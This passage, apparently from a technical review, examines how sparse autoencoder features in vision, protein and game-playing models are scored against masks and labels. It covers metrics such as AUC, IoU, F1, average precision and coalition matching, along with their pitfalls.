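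The p-value doesn't remove the problem either, because INVERT picks the best of 1,473 ImageNet concepts before combining them. At a significance level of 0.05, we would expect around 70 of those concepts to reach significance by chance for a unit that responds to none of them.

Most of an SAE feature's values are exactly zero, so most pairs of images are ties, a case that Bykov and colleagues had no reason to consider. Their formula counts a pair only if the image without the concept has the strictly lower activation, so a tie counts as a failure. An unrelated feature that is active on 1% of images would then have an expected AUC of about 0.01, not 0.5. The usual convention is to count a tie as half, which restores the chance level of 0.5. But a feature that is active on 30% of dog pictures and on nothing else would then get a mediocre AUC of (1 + 0.3)/2 = 0.65, despite having no false positives.

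Oikarinen and colleagues compared 18 scores by removing correct labels from a concept or adding wrong ones and checking whether the score dropped, as it should. IoU, F1, correlation, cosine similarity and the area under the precision–recall curve, which is closely related to average precision, passed. AUC and recall failed. On units with a known meaning, correlation, cosine similarity and the area under the precision–recall curve performed best overall, and none of them needs an activation threshold. These three are therefore better options than AUC for researchers who want to avoid choosing an activation threshold, but researchers must still decide how high a score must be before a feature counts as a dog feature.

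## What mask studies of sparse autoencoders have found

Stevens and colleagues used average precision in their ADE20K comparison, so they didn't need an activation threshold. They trained their SAEs on 100 million patch vectors that DINOv3, a successor to DINOv2, produced from ImageNet photographs. They used the masks only for testing, so the masks can't have shaped the features.

### Finding one feature per class

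To match features with classes, Stevens and colleagues used one-variable logistic regressions, which estimate from a feature's activation $z_i$ at a patch how likely the patch is to belong to the class:

$$P(\text{class} \mid z_i) = \sigma(w z_i + b)$$

The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and $w$ and $b$ are the fitted parameters. With 16,384 features and 150 classes, there are about 2.5 million regressions. Each class is represented by the feature with the lowest loss on ADE20K's training images, and that feature is scored on separate validation images, as in Net2Vec.

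The study reports four scores:

- Probe R is $1 - \mathcal{L}/\mathcal{L}_\pi$, where $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss of the fitted regression and $\mathcal{L}_\pi$ is the loss of one that knows only how common the class is. A value of 0 means that the feature adds nothing.
- Mean average precision (mAP) is the average precision of each class's feature, averaged over classes.
- Purity@16 looks at the 16 patches where a feature is most active and gives the share that have the same label.
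- Coverage is, as before, the share of classes that reach an average precision of 0.3.

| Method | Probe R | mAP | Purity@16 | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k-means | 0.001 | 0.031 | 0.795 | 0.026 |
| PCA | 0.259 | 0.093 | 0.612 | 0.079 |
| ReLU SAE | 0.425 | 0.313 | 0.748 | 0.417 |
| Matryoshka SAE | 0.402 | 0.319 | 0.808 | 0.450 |

K-means has almost the highest purity and almost no coverage. A cluster groups patches with similar vectors, so its most typical members usually share a label. But each patch belongs to only one of 16,384 clusters, so the average cluster holds 0.006% of the patches. If beds fill 1% of all patches, a cluster of that size containing only beds has under 1% of them. The best cluster for "person" was active on roads. Coverage penalises k-means for dividing the data so finely, and a comparison with fewer, larger clusters would have been fairer. Purity has the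 opposite bias because it ignores the patches of an object that a feature misses. It also doesn't require the 16 patches to come from different photographs, so one large bed could supply them all.

Stevens and colleagues report that the Matryoshka SAE's coverage was 7.9% higher than the ReLU SAE's in relative terms. It covered 68 classes and the ReLU SAE covered 63, a difference of 3.3 percentage points. (The study uses 151 classes for this score, while the benchmark usually has 150.) The table has no error bars, and the ReLU SAE does better on Probe R, so this is weak evidence that Matryoshka SAEs are better at finding objects.

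More importantly, 55% of the classes have no feature that reaches an average precision of 0.3, even with the better SAE. This threshold isn't demanding, since a feature that is active on only 30% of an object's patches and nowhere else has an average precision of about 0.3. But 0.3 is far above chance for a typical class, because the 150 classes share the patches and their average prevalence can't exceed 0.7%.

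The missing classes may be absent because DINOv3 doesn't represent them, because the SAE discarded the information, or because the SAE spread each class over many features. A linear probe (a linear classifier trained with labels on DINOv3's own vectors) would distinguish the first explanation from the other two, but the study doesn't include one.

### Fish parts, model size and depth

The same method did much better on FishVista, a collection of fish photographs with masks for ten body parts, such as the head, eye and dorsal fin. Stevens and colleagues trained a Matryoshka SAE on 56,300 fish images and scored it on 4,600 others. Mean average precision was 0.61, purity 0.931, and coverage 0.90, or nine of the ten parts.

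The fish SAE was trained on the same kind of picture it was tested on, whereas the SAE for ADE20K was trained on ImageNet and then tested on whole scenes. Ten parts of similar-looking animals are also easier to identify than 150 classes. We therefore shouldn't conclude that SAEs work better on anatomy than on furniture.

Chance could explain part of the higher average precision of common body parts. Rescaling each score to $(\text{AP} - p)/(1 - p)$, where $p$ is the prevalence, would show how much of the trend remains, because the rescaled score is 0 at chance and 1 for a perfect feature. Some of the trend would probably remain, since a feature for a common part lowers the reconstruction error on more patches and training therefore rewards it more. Stevens and colleagues suggest that finding rare structures may require more data, targeted sampling or different training methods.

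Coverage also depends heavily on the layer. In the largest DINOv3 model in the study, it rose from 0.079 at layer 14 to 0.384 at layer 22 and 0.450 at layer 24, the last one. So if an SAE has no chandelier feature at one layer, that is weak evidence about what the model represents at other layers. Coverage at the last layer also rose with model size, from 0.245 for the smallest model to 0.430 for the middle one and 0.450 for the largest. Probe R gives a different order, with the largest model last.

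### Maps with holes

*Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Selective Remapping of Visual Concepts During Adaptation* (Lim, Choi and colleagues, 2025) shows features' activation maps, which a single number per class can't convey. Its sparse autoencoder, PatchSAE, has 49,152 features and works on the patch vectors of CLIP's second-to-last layer, which form a 14 × 14 grid. Lim, Choi and colleagues use a feature's map as a soft mask. They multiply each patch of the picture by the feature's activation there, so that only the parts that activate the feature stay visible.

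In one example, Lim and colleagues compare two photographs of hens in different settings. One feature is active on the hen in both pictures, while features for "yellow" and "net" respond to other regions and only in one picture each. Unlike whole-image features, maps of where each feature is active can show that "hen" and "net" come from different parts of the same photograph. However, Lim and colleagues picked three interpretable features from the ten most active in each picture, and they didn't score the maps against annotations. The examples show that CLIP features can follow an object's position, but not how often they do.

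Many activation maps are incomplete. In *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*, Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026) describe maps with holes inside the object, and neighbouring patches of one region that activate different features. They call this spatial fragmentation and attribute it to the training loss. An ordinary SAE's loss is computed separately for each patch, so shuffling an image's patches would not change the total. The loss therefore does not favour one feature that covers a whole ceiling over two features that each cover a scattered half of it.

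The vectors themselves do have spatial structure. Mencattini and colleagues found that a patch's real neighbours predict its vector better than the same number of random patches from the same image. They therefore built an SAE, called SPATIAL-SAE, that splits each patch's features into a smooth group $\mathbf{s}$ and a local group $\mathbf{r}$. For the smooth group, the loss includes a penalty proportional to

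$$\sum_{\{i,j\}} \|\mathbf{s}_i - \mathbf{s}_j\|_2^2$$

where the sum runs over pairs of nearby patches, so it costs something for a smooth feature to be active on one patch and inactive on the next. The local group has the reverse incentive, which leaves room for edges and small objects.

A smoother feature map isn't necessarily more accurate. In the final version of SPATIAL-SAE, the smooth features at a patch depend only on the vectors of neighbouring patches. When such a feature fills a hole in the middle of a ceiling, the prediction is based on the surrounding ceiling patches. It is usually right, but it doesn't show that the patch's own vector contains the concept.

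### Scoring features against a linear probe

Mencattini and colleagues tested both kinds of SAE on DINOv2 vectors from ADE20K, with 3,072 features and about 16 active at each patch. For each class they found the feature with the highest F1 and divided its F1 by that of a linear probe:

$$\text{normalised F1} = \frac{100}{|\mathcal{C}|} \sum_{c \in \mathcal{C}} \frac{F_1(\text{best feature}, c)}{F_1(\text{linear probe}, c)}$$

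This provides the ceiling that the DINOv3 study lacks. A low ratio means that a classifier can read the information but no single feature captures it. $\mathcal{C}$ includes only classes on which the probe's F1 is above 0.6, so the average excludes objects that DINOv2 itself represents poorly.

To calculate F1, Mencattini and colleagues count a feature as active wherever its value is even slightly above zero. As in Net2Vec, they score each class using only images that contain it, so a feature for animals in general could get a nearly perfect score for zebras. They also choose the best feature and score it on the same images, so luck can raise the result. These choices apply to both kinds of SAE, so they affect the absolute scores more than the comparison.

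Their second measure, region coherence, looks at all the features together. It takes pairs of patches and computes the cosine similarity of their feature activations, which is high when the same features are active in similar proportions. If $s_{\text{within}}(\delta)$ is the average similarity of two patches from the same annotated region at distance $\delta$, and $s_{\text{between}}(\delta)$ is the average for two patches from different regions, then

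$$\text{coherence} = \frac{100}{|\Delta|} \sum_{\delta \in \Delta} \big[ s_{\text{within}}(\delta) - s_{\text{between}}(\delta) \big]$$

where $\Delta$ is the set of distances at which both kinds of pair occur. Comparing pairs at equal distances is necessary because nearby patches are more likely both to lie in one region and to resemble each other anyway.

With TopK SAEs, the spatial version raised normalised F1 from 57.5 to 65.4 and region coherence from 15.5 to 25.9. For a class on which the probe has an F1 of 0.8, the gain in normalised F1 is equivalent to a rise in F1 from 0.46 to 0.52, or in IoU from 0.30 to 0.35. The improvement is modest, and the best single feature still falls well short of the probe.

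Both scores also improved for the three other SAE types. The researchers then retrained everything on COCO-Stuff, a second set of photographs with masks, without changing the settings. Normalised F1 rose by 1.4 to 7.1 points, depending on the SAE type, and coherence by 6.5 to 9.0. Ratings by a language model that didn't know which SAE was which also improved.

Region coherence is risky to use alone because maps can follow the borders between regions without any feature matching an object. In one experiment on a simplified version of SPATIAL-SAE, raising the spatial penalty from 0.01 to 0.1 increased coherence by a median of 16 points while normalised F1 fell by 43.

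### The price in reconstruction

The spatial version of the TopK SAE explains 52.4% of the variance in DINOv2's vectors, compared with 70.4% for the ordinary version. Mencattini and colleagues accept this because better reconstruction doesn't necessarily mean better features. We can examine the trade-off more closely using their results for different numbers of active features.

| Active features per patch | Ordinary: variance explained (%) | Ordinary: normalised F1 | Spatial: variance explained (%) | Spatial: normalised F1 |
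|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 61.1 | 58.0 | 45.1 | 67.0 |
| 16 | 70.4 | 57.5 | 52.4 | 65.4 |
| 64 | 83.3 | 52.6 | 61.1 | 61.0 |
| 256 | 91.2 | 48.0 | 69.1 | 57.3 |

The spatial SAE scores 8 to 9 points higher in normalised F1 than the ordinary SAE with the same number of active features, but most of this difference disappears when the two reconstruct about equally well. The ordinary SAE with 8 active features and the spatial SAE with 64 both explain 61.1% of the variance, and their scores differ by 3 points. With 16 and 256 active features respectively, they explain 70.4% and 69.1%, and their scores differ by no more than 0.2 points.

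The spatial prior still has a benefit that making the ordinary TopK SAE sparser doesn't reproduce within the tested range. The TopK SAE never scores above 58.0, even when it explains only 61.1% of the variance. The prior is more useful if we want a few clean object maps than if we want a full account of what the model represents.

Normalised F1 falls as more features are active, most steeply for ordinary ReLU SAEs, where it drops from 51.5 with 8 active features to 27.8 with 256. Since every positive value counts as active, some of this drop may come from weak activations that a higher threshold would remove. The study doesn't vary the threshold, so we can't tell how much.

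### Comparing activation inside the masks

Another way to avoid the activation threshold is to measure how much of the activation inside an object's mask belongs to each feature. *ESSI* does this for SDXL-Turbo, an image generator, so its features describe how a model draws horses, which may differ from how another model recognises them. It generates pictures of 20 kinds of object and asks SAM 3, an automatic segmentation model, to outline the object in each. Let $\mu_i(c)$ be the average activation of feature $i$ inside the masks of concept $c$, and $\mu_i(\neg c)$ the average inside the masks of the other 19 concepts. Leaving out a small constant that prevents division by zero, the score is

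$$\text{score}(i, c) = \frac{\mu_i(c)}{\sum_j \mu_j(c)} - \frac{\mu_i(\neg c)}{\sum_j \mu_j(\neg c)}$$

If a feature supplies 4% of all activation inside horse masks and 1% inside the other masks, its score for "horse" is the difference, 0.03. The score favours strong features over specific ones. A feature that supplies 0.5% of the activation on horses and none elsewhere scores 0.005, while a general animal feature with 12% on horses and 8% elsewhere scores 0.04, the highest of the three.

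Activation outside the masks doesn't affect the ranking, so a feature that is active on the horse isn't ranked lower for also being active on the surrounding grass. *ESSI* addresses this in a second step by training a classifier, using only the top-ranked features, to tell patches inside the mask from patches outside it in the same pictures. It looks for the smallest number of features that gives 95% of the accuracy possible with all of them.

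That target is too easy to meet when objects are small. If an object fills less than 5% of the patches, a classifier that labels every patch "background" is right more than 95% of the time, so the search can stop at one feature, whatever that feature responds to. Precision and recall would reveal this problem.

It isn't clear that the masks improve the ranking. SAeUron, an earlier method, computes the same score over whole images. *ESSI* compares the two methods on removing an object from generated pictures while leaving other objects recognisable. On a scale where 1 is perfect, SAeUron gets 0.960 and *ESSI* 0.911, or 0.850 and 0.833 when the removal strengths are chosen automatically. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the masks, because the methods differ in other ways and SAeUron uses about 9,000 times as much computation to select its features.

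### Masks made by the model itself

Unlike SAM 3's masks, which are at least independent of the model under study, the masks in *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities* (Liao, Yang and Wei, 2026) come from the model itself. The paper studies Qwen2.5-VL, which processes images and text together, and groups the patches of each image into clusters. Two patches are likely to share a cluster if they attend strongly to each other and lie close together. Each feature is scored on each image by the IoU between its active patches and the cluster that fits them best.

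Using clusters requires no annotators and can pick up regions that nobody has a name for. But Liao and colleagues also use the clusters to train their SAE. One extra term in the loss discourages a feature from being active in several clusters, and another encourages the patches of a cluster to share a small set of features. At layer 15, the average IoU was 0.516 with an ordinary SAE and 0.594 with theirs. An increase was expected because the training rewards agreement with the clusters. The result can't show that the clusters correspond to objects, and Liao and colleagues are wrong to call them "ground truth labels".

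A second problem with the score, which would remain even if the clusters were perfect, is that the best cluster is chosen separately for each image. A feature could match a dog in one photograph, a lamp in the next and a patch of sky in a third, and still have a high average IoU. Network Dissection avoids this by adding up the overlap with one concept at a time across images.

Other results in the same study suggest that better agreement with the clusters doesn't mean cleaner features. The researchers used a separate vision-language model to measure how similar the regions that activate a feature are to each other. For features that respond to both images and text, this similarity rose at every layer tested. For features that respond only to images, it fell at layers 10, 15 and 20, and these features became much more common. At layer 15, their share grew from 27% to 58%. Weighted by the two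 groups' shares, the average visual similarity at that layer fell from about 0.49 to 0.47, even though the IoU rose. At layer 5, it rose from 0.51 to 0.54. This check isn't fully independent of the clusters, because Liao and colleagues selected the images partly by their overlap with them.

They also measured how much the active features overlap between patches in the same cluster. The average overlap was 0.199 without the extra loss terms and 0.153 with both. So with both terms the features fitted the clusters better, but patches within a cluster shared them less, which is the kind of fragmentation that Mencattini and colleagues set out to reduce. Scoring both SAEs on masks drawn by people, as the studies on ADE20K do, is the obvious remedy for the circularity.

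### Features that lie beside the object

Human masks mark where objects are, but a feature can have a clear meaning without covering an object. In *Into the Rabbit Hull*, Fel, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained an SAE with 32,000 features on DINOv2. To find which features matter for particular tasks, they took linear classifiers that perform a task from DINOv2's vectors and calculated how much each feature contributes to the output.

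For segmentation on ADE20K, the 50 most important features were all active along the contours of objects. Some followed animal ears and others the edges of towers. Such features score poorly against object masks. A square object 8 patches wide covers 64 patches, 28 of them on its edge, so a feature active on exactly those 28 has an IoU of 0.44. For an object 12 patches wide, the IoU is 0.31. If the feature is also active on the edges of other classes, its score for any one class will be much lower. Scoring features against patches that contain pixels from two classes could be a better test, since those patches must lie on a boundary and can be found from the existing annotations.

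Boundary features also complicate the case for smoother maps. Mencattini and colleagues report that SPATIAL-SAE loses most of its accuracy at high spatial frequencies (patterns that change quickly from patch to patch). The ordinary SAE's lead in variance explained grows from 0.11 at low frequencies to 0.37 at high ones. Mencattini and colleagues say concepts are not found at high frequencies, but edges are, and Fel and colleagues report that a segmentation classifier uses edges most. SPATIAL-SAE reserves some features for local detail (384 of 3,072 in the TopK version), but following a contour can't improve their region coherence, because that measure excludes boundary patches.

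Fel and colleagues found that, for many ImageNet classes, the features important for classification include one that is active across most of the picture except on the object. They call these "Elsewhere" features. When they masked out the object, the activation in the background disappeared too, which suggests that the feature depends on the object and doesn't simply represent background. Attention makes two interpretations possible. The feature may mean "the object is in this picture, but not at this patch", or evidence about the object may be spread over the patches around it, a possibility Fel and colleagues leave open.

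Suppose a rabbit covers 40 of a picture's 256 patches and an Elsewhere feature is active on the other 216, which all show grass. In this picture, the feature's IoU is 0 with the rabbit and 1 with the grass, so a search for the best-fitting concept could easily label it "grass", at least if the score only counts pictures with rabbits. Stevens and colleagues use logistic regression, which can give a feature a negative weight so that low activation predicts the class. This wouldn't help much either, because the feature is also inactive on every patch of every picture without a rabbit, and those patches vastly outnumber the ones that show a rabbit.

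Fel and colleagues support their interpretation with examples but don't estimate how many of the 32,000 features behave like this. For the features that do, the label depends on whether we score patches or whole pictures. An Elsewhere feature that fails completely when scored against rabbit masks would look like an excellent rabbit feature in a test with image labels, because it is active on pictures with a rabbit and inactive on the rest.

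## Matching features to image labels, singly and in groups

Segmentation masks take a lot of work to make, and many image collections only have labels that list what each picture shows. Researchers can test features against these labels by treating each image as a single location, but the test then ignores where the object is in the image.

### One feature per label

Klotz and colleagues work this way, with SAEs trained on class-token vectors. Each label $a$ becomes a vector $\mathbf{y}_a$ with a one for every image that has the label and a zero for every other image. Each feature $l$ becomes a vector $\mathbf{z}^l$ of the same length, with a one wherever its activation is above zero. The match is the feature with the highest F1:

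$$l^*_a = \arg\max_l F_1(\mathbf{y}_a, \mathbf{z}^l)$$

Klotz and colleagues found the feature that best matched the label "sports ball" in COCO, a large set of everyday photographs. The four images that activated it most all showed tennis, and one of them had neither the label nor a visible ball. As long as balls and tennis courts usually appear together, F1 can't be used to distinguish a ball feature from a tennis feature.

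Setting the threshold at zero also limits the scores. In three of the four SAE types that Klotz and colleagues tested, 32 features are active per image regardless of dictionary size, so the average feature is active on fewer images as the dictionary grows. As with IoU, the activity rate $q$ and the prevalence $p$ determine the maximum score, which for F1 is $2\min(p,q)/(p+q)$. The table gives this maximum for a feature with the average activity rate.

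| Dictionary size | Average activity rate | Highest F1, $p$ = 10% | Highest F1, $p$ = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 25% | 0.57 | 0.08 |
| 256 | 12.5% | 0.89 | 0.15 |
| 512 | 6.3% | 0.77 | 0.28 |
| 1,024 | 3.1% | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| 2,048 | 1.6% | 0.27 | 0.78 |
| 4,096 | 0.8% | 0.14 | 0.88 |

Small dictionaries therefore suit common labels and large ones suit rare labels, regardless of what the features mean. The feature that best matches a label can be much more or less active than the average feature, so these are not limits on the SAE as a whole.

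### Splitting and absorption

An SAE can capture a concept completely without having any single feature that matches it. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues studied this in language models in *A is for Absorption* (2024), using a concept that is easy to check, the first letter of a word. One SAE for Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, split "starts with L" between a feature for the capital letter and one for the lower-case letter.

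If a concept is divided evenly among $m$ features that respond to nothing else, each has a precision of 1 and a recall of $1/m$, so

$$F_1 = \frac{2}{m+1}$$

If several features split a label's images evenly and fire on no other images, each feature's F1 is 0.67 for two features, 0.5 for three and 0.33 for five. A feature that is too broad by the same factor gets the same score. If it covers $m$ equally common species and we score it against one of them, its recall is 1 and its precision is $1/m$. An F1 of 0.5 could therefore come from a feature that fires on only a third of dog images or from one that fires on all images of dogs, cats and horses. Distinguishing the two requires reporting precision and recall separately.

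Splitting is fairly harmless, since the parts are easy to recognise. Absorption is harder to notice. Another Gemma SAE had a feature that was active on most words starting with S, with an F1 of 0.81, but on "short" it was inactive and a feature for that specific word was active instead. The "short" feature's direction was only about a fifth as closely aligned with "starts with S" as the main feature's, but it was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount. Switching it off had by far the largest effect on the model's ability to name the first letter. The effect disappeared when Chanin and colleagues first removed the "starts with S" component from its direction.

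The sparsity penalty explains this. Suppose "dog" and "dalmatian" are perpendicular directions of length 1, and every picture of a dalmatian contains both. If the SAE has a separate feature for each, both features activate at 1 and the $L_1$ penalty is 2. The SAE could instead learn one feature that points halfway between the two directions, which reconstructs the vector equally well with a single activation of $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$. Training therefore favours a dog feature that doesn't activate on dalmatians.

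Chanin and colleagues reproduced the effect with artificial data. A parent concept was present in 25% of inputs and a child concept in 5%, always together with the parent. The SAE learned a parent feature that was active only when the child was absent. This feature has perfect precision but a recall of only 0.20/0.25 = 0.8, so its F1 is 0.89. Each additional absorbed child would lower the F1 further.

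The researchers found absorption in every SAE they tested, with more in wider and sparser ones. They tested only language models, so we don't know how common it is in vision. But the argument depends only on nested concepts and a sparsity penalty, and object categories are nested almost by definition. A gallery of a dog feature's top images wouldn't reveal that the feature is never active on dalmatians.

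### Building a coalition

Klotz and colleagues respond to these problems by matching each label to a coalition, a small group of features that count as active whenever at least one of them is. The simplest way to build one would be to take the features with the highest individual F1, but these often respond to the same images. Their method, Fully-Binary Matching Pursuit, looks for features that complement each other:

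1. List all the images that have the label. None of them is covered yet.
2. Score every feature against the uncovered images using $F_{0.5}$, and pick the best one.
3. Remove the images on which that feature is active from the list.
4. Join the feature to the coalition with a logical OR.
5. Compare the coalition with the full label using F1. If F1 hasn't risen, drop the new feature and stop. Otherwise, return to step 2 until the coalition reaches a maximum size.

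The score in step 2 belongs to a family that includes F1 as the case $\beta = 1$:

$$F_\beta = \frac{(1+\beta^2) \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\beta^2 \cdot \text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Setting $\beta$ to 0.5 gives precision more weight than recall. This makes sense because later features can add missing images, but combining features with OR can never remove a false positive.

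Suppose a concept is present in images 1 to 6 and absent from all others. Three features are available.

| Feature | Active on images | Precision | Recall | F1 | $F_{0.5}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1–3 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| B | 4–5 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| C | 1–5 and 7–9 | 0.63 | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.66 |

One-to-one matching picks C, with an F1 of 0.71. The pursuit starts with A, which leaves images 4, 5 and 6 uncovered. On these images, B has an $F_{0.5}$ of 0.91 and C only 0.29, because images 1 to 3 now count as false positives for C, as 7 to 9 already did. A and B cover images 1 to 5 with no false positives, for an F1 of 0.91. No feature is active on image 6, and adding C would lower F1 to 0.71, so the pursuit stops.

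Using F1 in step 2 would have given a worse result, because the pursuit would have started with C, found no feature to cover image 6, and stopped at 0.71.

An OR can only join alternatives, such as capital and lower-case L. Klotz and colleagues motivate their method with a different kind of example, in which "striped belly" is split into a feature for stripes and a feature for bellies. Here an OR would accept any bird with stripes or a visible belly, when the label requires both. (The paper's formula for the final score does print AND, but the algorithm uses OR. With AND, the coalition of A and B would not be active on any image.)

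### Results on birds and everyday scenes

Klotz and colleagues tested the method on two sets of photographs. CUB has pictures of birds labeled for 312 attributes, such as bill shape and breast pattern, and COCO has labels for 80 kinds of object. They trained JumpReLU, TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs, with dictionary sizes from 128 to 4,096. The score for an SAE is its average F1 over all labels, minus the average F1 of an untrained SAE under the same matching procedure.

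Coalitions of up to three features scored higher than single features for all four SAE types on both data sets, and choosing features by $F_{0.5}$ usually worked best. On birds, the advantage was larger with DINOv2 than with CLIP because its single features matched poorly at every dictionary size. How the coalition is built also makes a big difference. For Matryoshka SAEs on COCO with ten features per label, taking the features with the highest individual F1 scored 0.08 with 256 features in the dictionary and 0.16 with 2,048, while the pursuit scored 0.34 and 0.40.

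For CLIP on birds, coalition scores peaked at a dictionary size of 256 for Matryoshka SAEs, 512 for BatchTopK and 2,048 for TopK, and they were still rising at 4,096 for JumpReLU. An average image has about 32 of the 312 attributes, so the average attribute appears in about 10% of images. For such an attribute, the ceilings in the table above are highest at dictionary sizes of 256 and 512. That may help explain the Matryoshka and BatchTopK peaks, but TopK SAEs have the same average activity rate and peaked at a much larger size, so there must be other causes.

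On COCO, the scores were higher and stayed stable or kept improving as dictionaries grew. Klotz and colleagues suggest that more complex scenes need more features. Another reason may be that COCO labels are rarer, which would favour larger dictionaries. A photograph seldom shows more than a few of the 80 objects, so the typical COCO label is probably rarer than the typical bird attribute.

All the SAEs scored well below a linear probe on the bird attributes, so CLIP's vectors contain information about these attributes that small coalitions don't recover. Mencattini and colleagues found something similar for single patch features and masks.

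Another matching method uses the strength of each activation. It was competitive on COCO with small and moderate dictionaries, but its scores on birds were close to zero. This suggests that reducing activations to ones and zeros doesn't cause the low scores, although the score itself ignores strength and so favours matching methods that also ignore it.

### When a coalition becomes a classifier

For one TopK SAE on the bird photographs, Klotz and colleagues raised the maximum number of features per attribute from three to 20. Half of the attributes used five or fewer, and very few used more than ten. The researchers suspect that the SAE hasn't properly learned attributes that need so many features.

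Those sizes depend on the stopping rule, which accepts any increase in F1, however small. Chanin and colleagues use a stricter rule to count splits in language models. They train a small classifier on the best $k$ features and count another split only if adding a feature raises F1 by more than 0.03. A similar minimum would probably shrink many of the bird coalitions, since average scores level off after about three features.

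Large groups of features can match labels unrelated to the features' meaning. In the limiting case that Gao and colleagues describe, where every input has its own feature, we could match any label perfectly, even "taken on a Tuesday", by joining the features of all the images that have it. Realistic features are broader, but the search still has many chances to find a match by luck. A dictionary of 4,096 features contains over 11 billion possible groups of three, although the pursuit examines only a small fraction of them.

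Klotz and colleagues don't describe scoring the coalitions on different images from those used to choose them. Subtracting the untrained SAE's score corrects for some chance matches, but the trained SAE's features could still fit peculiarities of those images. Scoring the coalitions on separate images, as Net2Vec does for single units, would test for this more directly.

A group of features can perform well on new images without representing the concept. Features for saddles, riding hats and paddocks might together identify most photographs of horses, even in new collections, although none of them is a horse feature. Features for foals, horses' heads and distant horses would instead be a case of splitting. Both groups could get the same F1, so evaluators have to examine each feature individually. Pictures that separate horses from their usual surroundings, such as empty paddocks, would be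 especially useful for this.

I would therefore treat a high coalition score as evidence that the SAE has kept the information needed to recognise an object. It supports a claim about an "object feature" only when each feature in the coalition responds to some kind, part or view of the object.

### Wrong, narrow and rare labels

Problems with the labels can also cause a low score. Klotz and colleagues show three bird attributes that a TopK SAE with 256 features matched poorly, each for a different reason.

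For "orange upperparts", three of the four images that most activated the coalition lacked the label because the birds' orange was on their underparts. The coalition had captured the colour but not its position, so its concept was broader than the label. Adding features couldn't fix this, because combining features with OR can broaden a match but not narrow it.

For "striped breast", the birds in the top images did have stripes, though one showed them only partly and another had the wrong label. Suppose annotators miss a share $m$ of the images that show a concept. A feature that is active on exactly the right images then gets

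$$F_1 = \frac{2(1-m)}{2-m}$$

which is 0.89 if they miss 20% and 0.67 if they miss half. False labels do more damage when a concept is rare. If an attribute is present in 1% of images and annotators wrongly mark it on 1% of the rest, about half of the positive labels are wrong and the same perfect feature scores 0.67.

None of the four top images for "purple underparts" showed the attribute. Klotz and colleagues suggest that the SAE's training data contained too few purple birds for it to learn a feature for them. Dictionary size may also have contributed, since features in a dictionary of 256 are active on 12.5% of images on average, far too many for a rare attribute. The failure therefore doesn't show that CLIP lacks a representation of purple plumage.

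### Labels that form a hierarchy

A flat list of labels also penalises features for broader categories, such as a dog feature when the list contains only breeds.

In *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025) use WordNet, a hierarchical database of concepts that includes ImageNet's 1,000 classes. For each feature, they find the narrowest WordNet category that contains all the classes on which the feature is active. The feature's ontological coverage is the share of that category's ImageNet classes on which it is active. For instance, a feature active on three of a category's four classes has a coverage of 0.75.

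One study trained SAEs on class-token vectors from all 40 layers of a DINOv2 model and compared their features with random directions and with the model's own units.

| | Number tested | Coverage above 0.75 | Coverage above 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own units | 61,440 | 0 | 0 |
| Random directions | 491,520 | 6 | 6 |
| SAE features | 491,520 | 593 | 479 |

The SAE features do much better than either alternative, but only about one in a thousand has a coverage above 0.99. Most of the SAE features that pass 0.75 also pass 0.99, so choosing between these two acceptance thresholds has a fairly small effect. Ninety layer-36 features that respond to more than one class had perfect coverage. Their categories included whales, warships, woodwind instruments, and a group containing sharks and rays.

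A single stray class can greatly reduce coverage, as Olson and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose a feature is active on grey whales, killer whales and sports cars. If the narrowest category containing all three includes all of ImageNet, the feature's coverage is 0.003. Without the cars, its coverage could be 1. A feature active on only one class always has a coverage of 1. Coverage also doesn't measure how many images of each class activate the feature. A feature could have perfect coverage of whales and still be inactive on many whale photographs, so it would be useful to report F1 against the broader category too.

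### An acceptance threshold for proteins

Researchers outside vision have tested SAEs with more precise labels. In *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou (2024) studied ESM-2, a model trained on protein sequences. A protein is a chain of amino acids, which are analogous to image patches. Structures such as binding sites and domains are analogous to objects, and Swiss-Prot, an expert-maintained database, records which amino acids belong to them.

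Simon and Zou compared features with 433 Swiss-Prot concepts. They rescaled each feature so that its highest activation was 1, tried five activation thresholds between 0 and 0.8, and kept the threshold with the best F1. A feature counted as matching a concept if its F1 was above 0.5 on 25,000 proteins and again on another 25,000. Up to 2,548 features in a layer matched a concept, and they covered up to 143 concepts. At most 46 of the model's neurons matched a concept, and they covered 15.

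Simon and Zou use an unusual definition of recall. They count a protein domain as found if the feature is active anywhere in it, but still calculate precision for each amino acid. For example, one feature is active on two particular amino acids in every tyrosine recombinase domain, a structure hundreds of amino acids long. Its precision is 1, but its recall per amino acid is 0.011, which gives an F1 of 0.02. Counting by domain raises both recall and F1 to 1.

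The same approach could help with segmentation masks, where a feature active only on dogs' noses has a very low IoU for "dog". But it makes the acceptance threshold easier to pass. A feature that is active somewhere in every domain needs a precision of only 1/3 to reach an F1 of 0.5, so up to two-thirds of the amino acids it activates on can be outside the domains.

Some features passed the threshold for a concept narrower than the one they responded to. Three features matched the beta barrels (barrel-shaped structures) of TonB-dependent receptors, with F1 scores of 0.998, 0.793 and 0.611. Only the highest-scoring feature was specific to these receptors. The other two responded to beta barrels in general, so naming them after the receptors would be a mistake, even though both scored above the 0.5 threshold.

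Even expert annotations have gaps. One feature was active at a fixed position in a motif called the Nudix box, and Swiss-Prot had a label for that motif in all but one of the proteins that strongly activated the feature. Simon and Zou found a Nudix motif listed for the remaining protein in another database, InterPro. Without such outside confirmation, a researcher could defend almost any match by treating false positives as missing labels.

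### Exact labels from board games

Board games avoid this uncertainty, because the rules and the list of moves determine where every piece is. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, trained SAEs on two language models that had learned chess and Othello from written lists of moves. They used 768 labels for chess, one for each combination of square and piece type (such as "white knight on f3"), and 128 for Othello.

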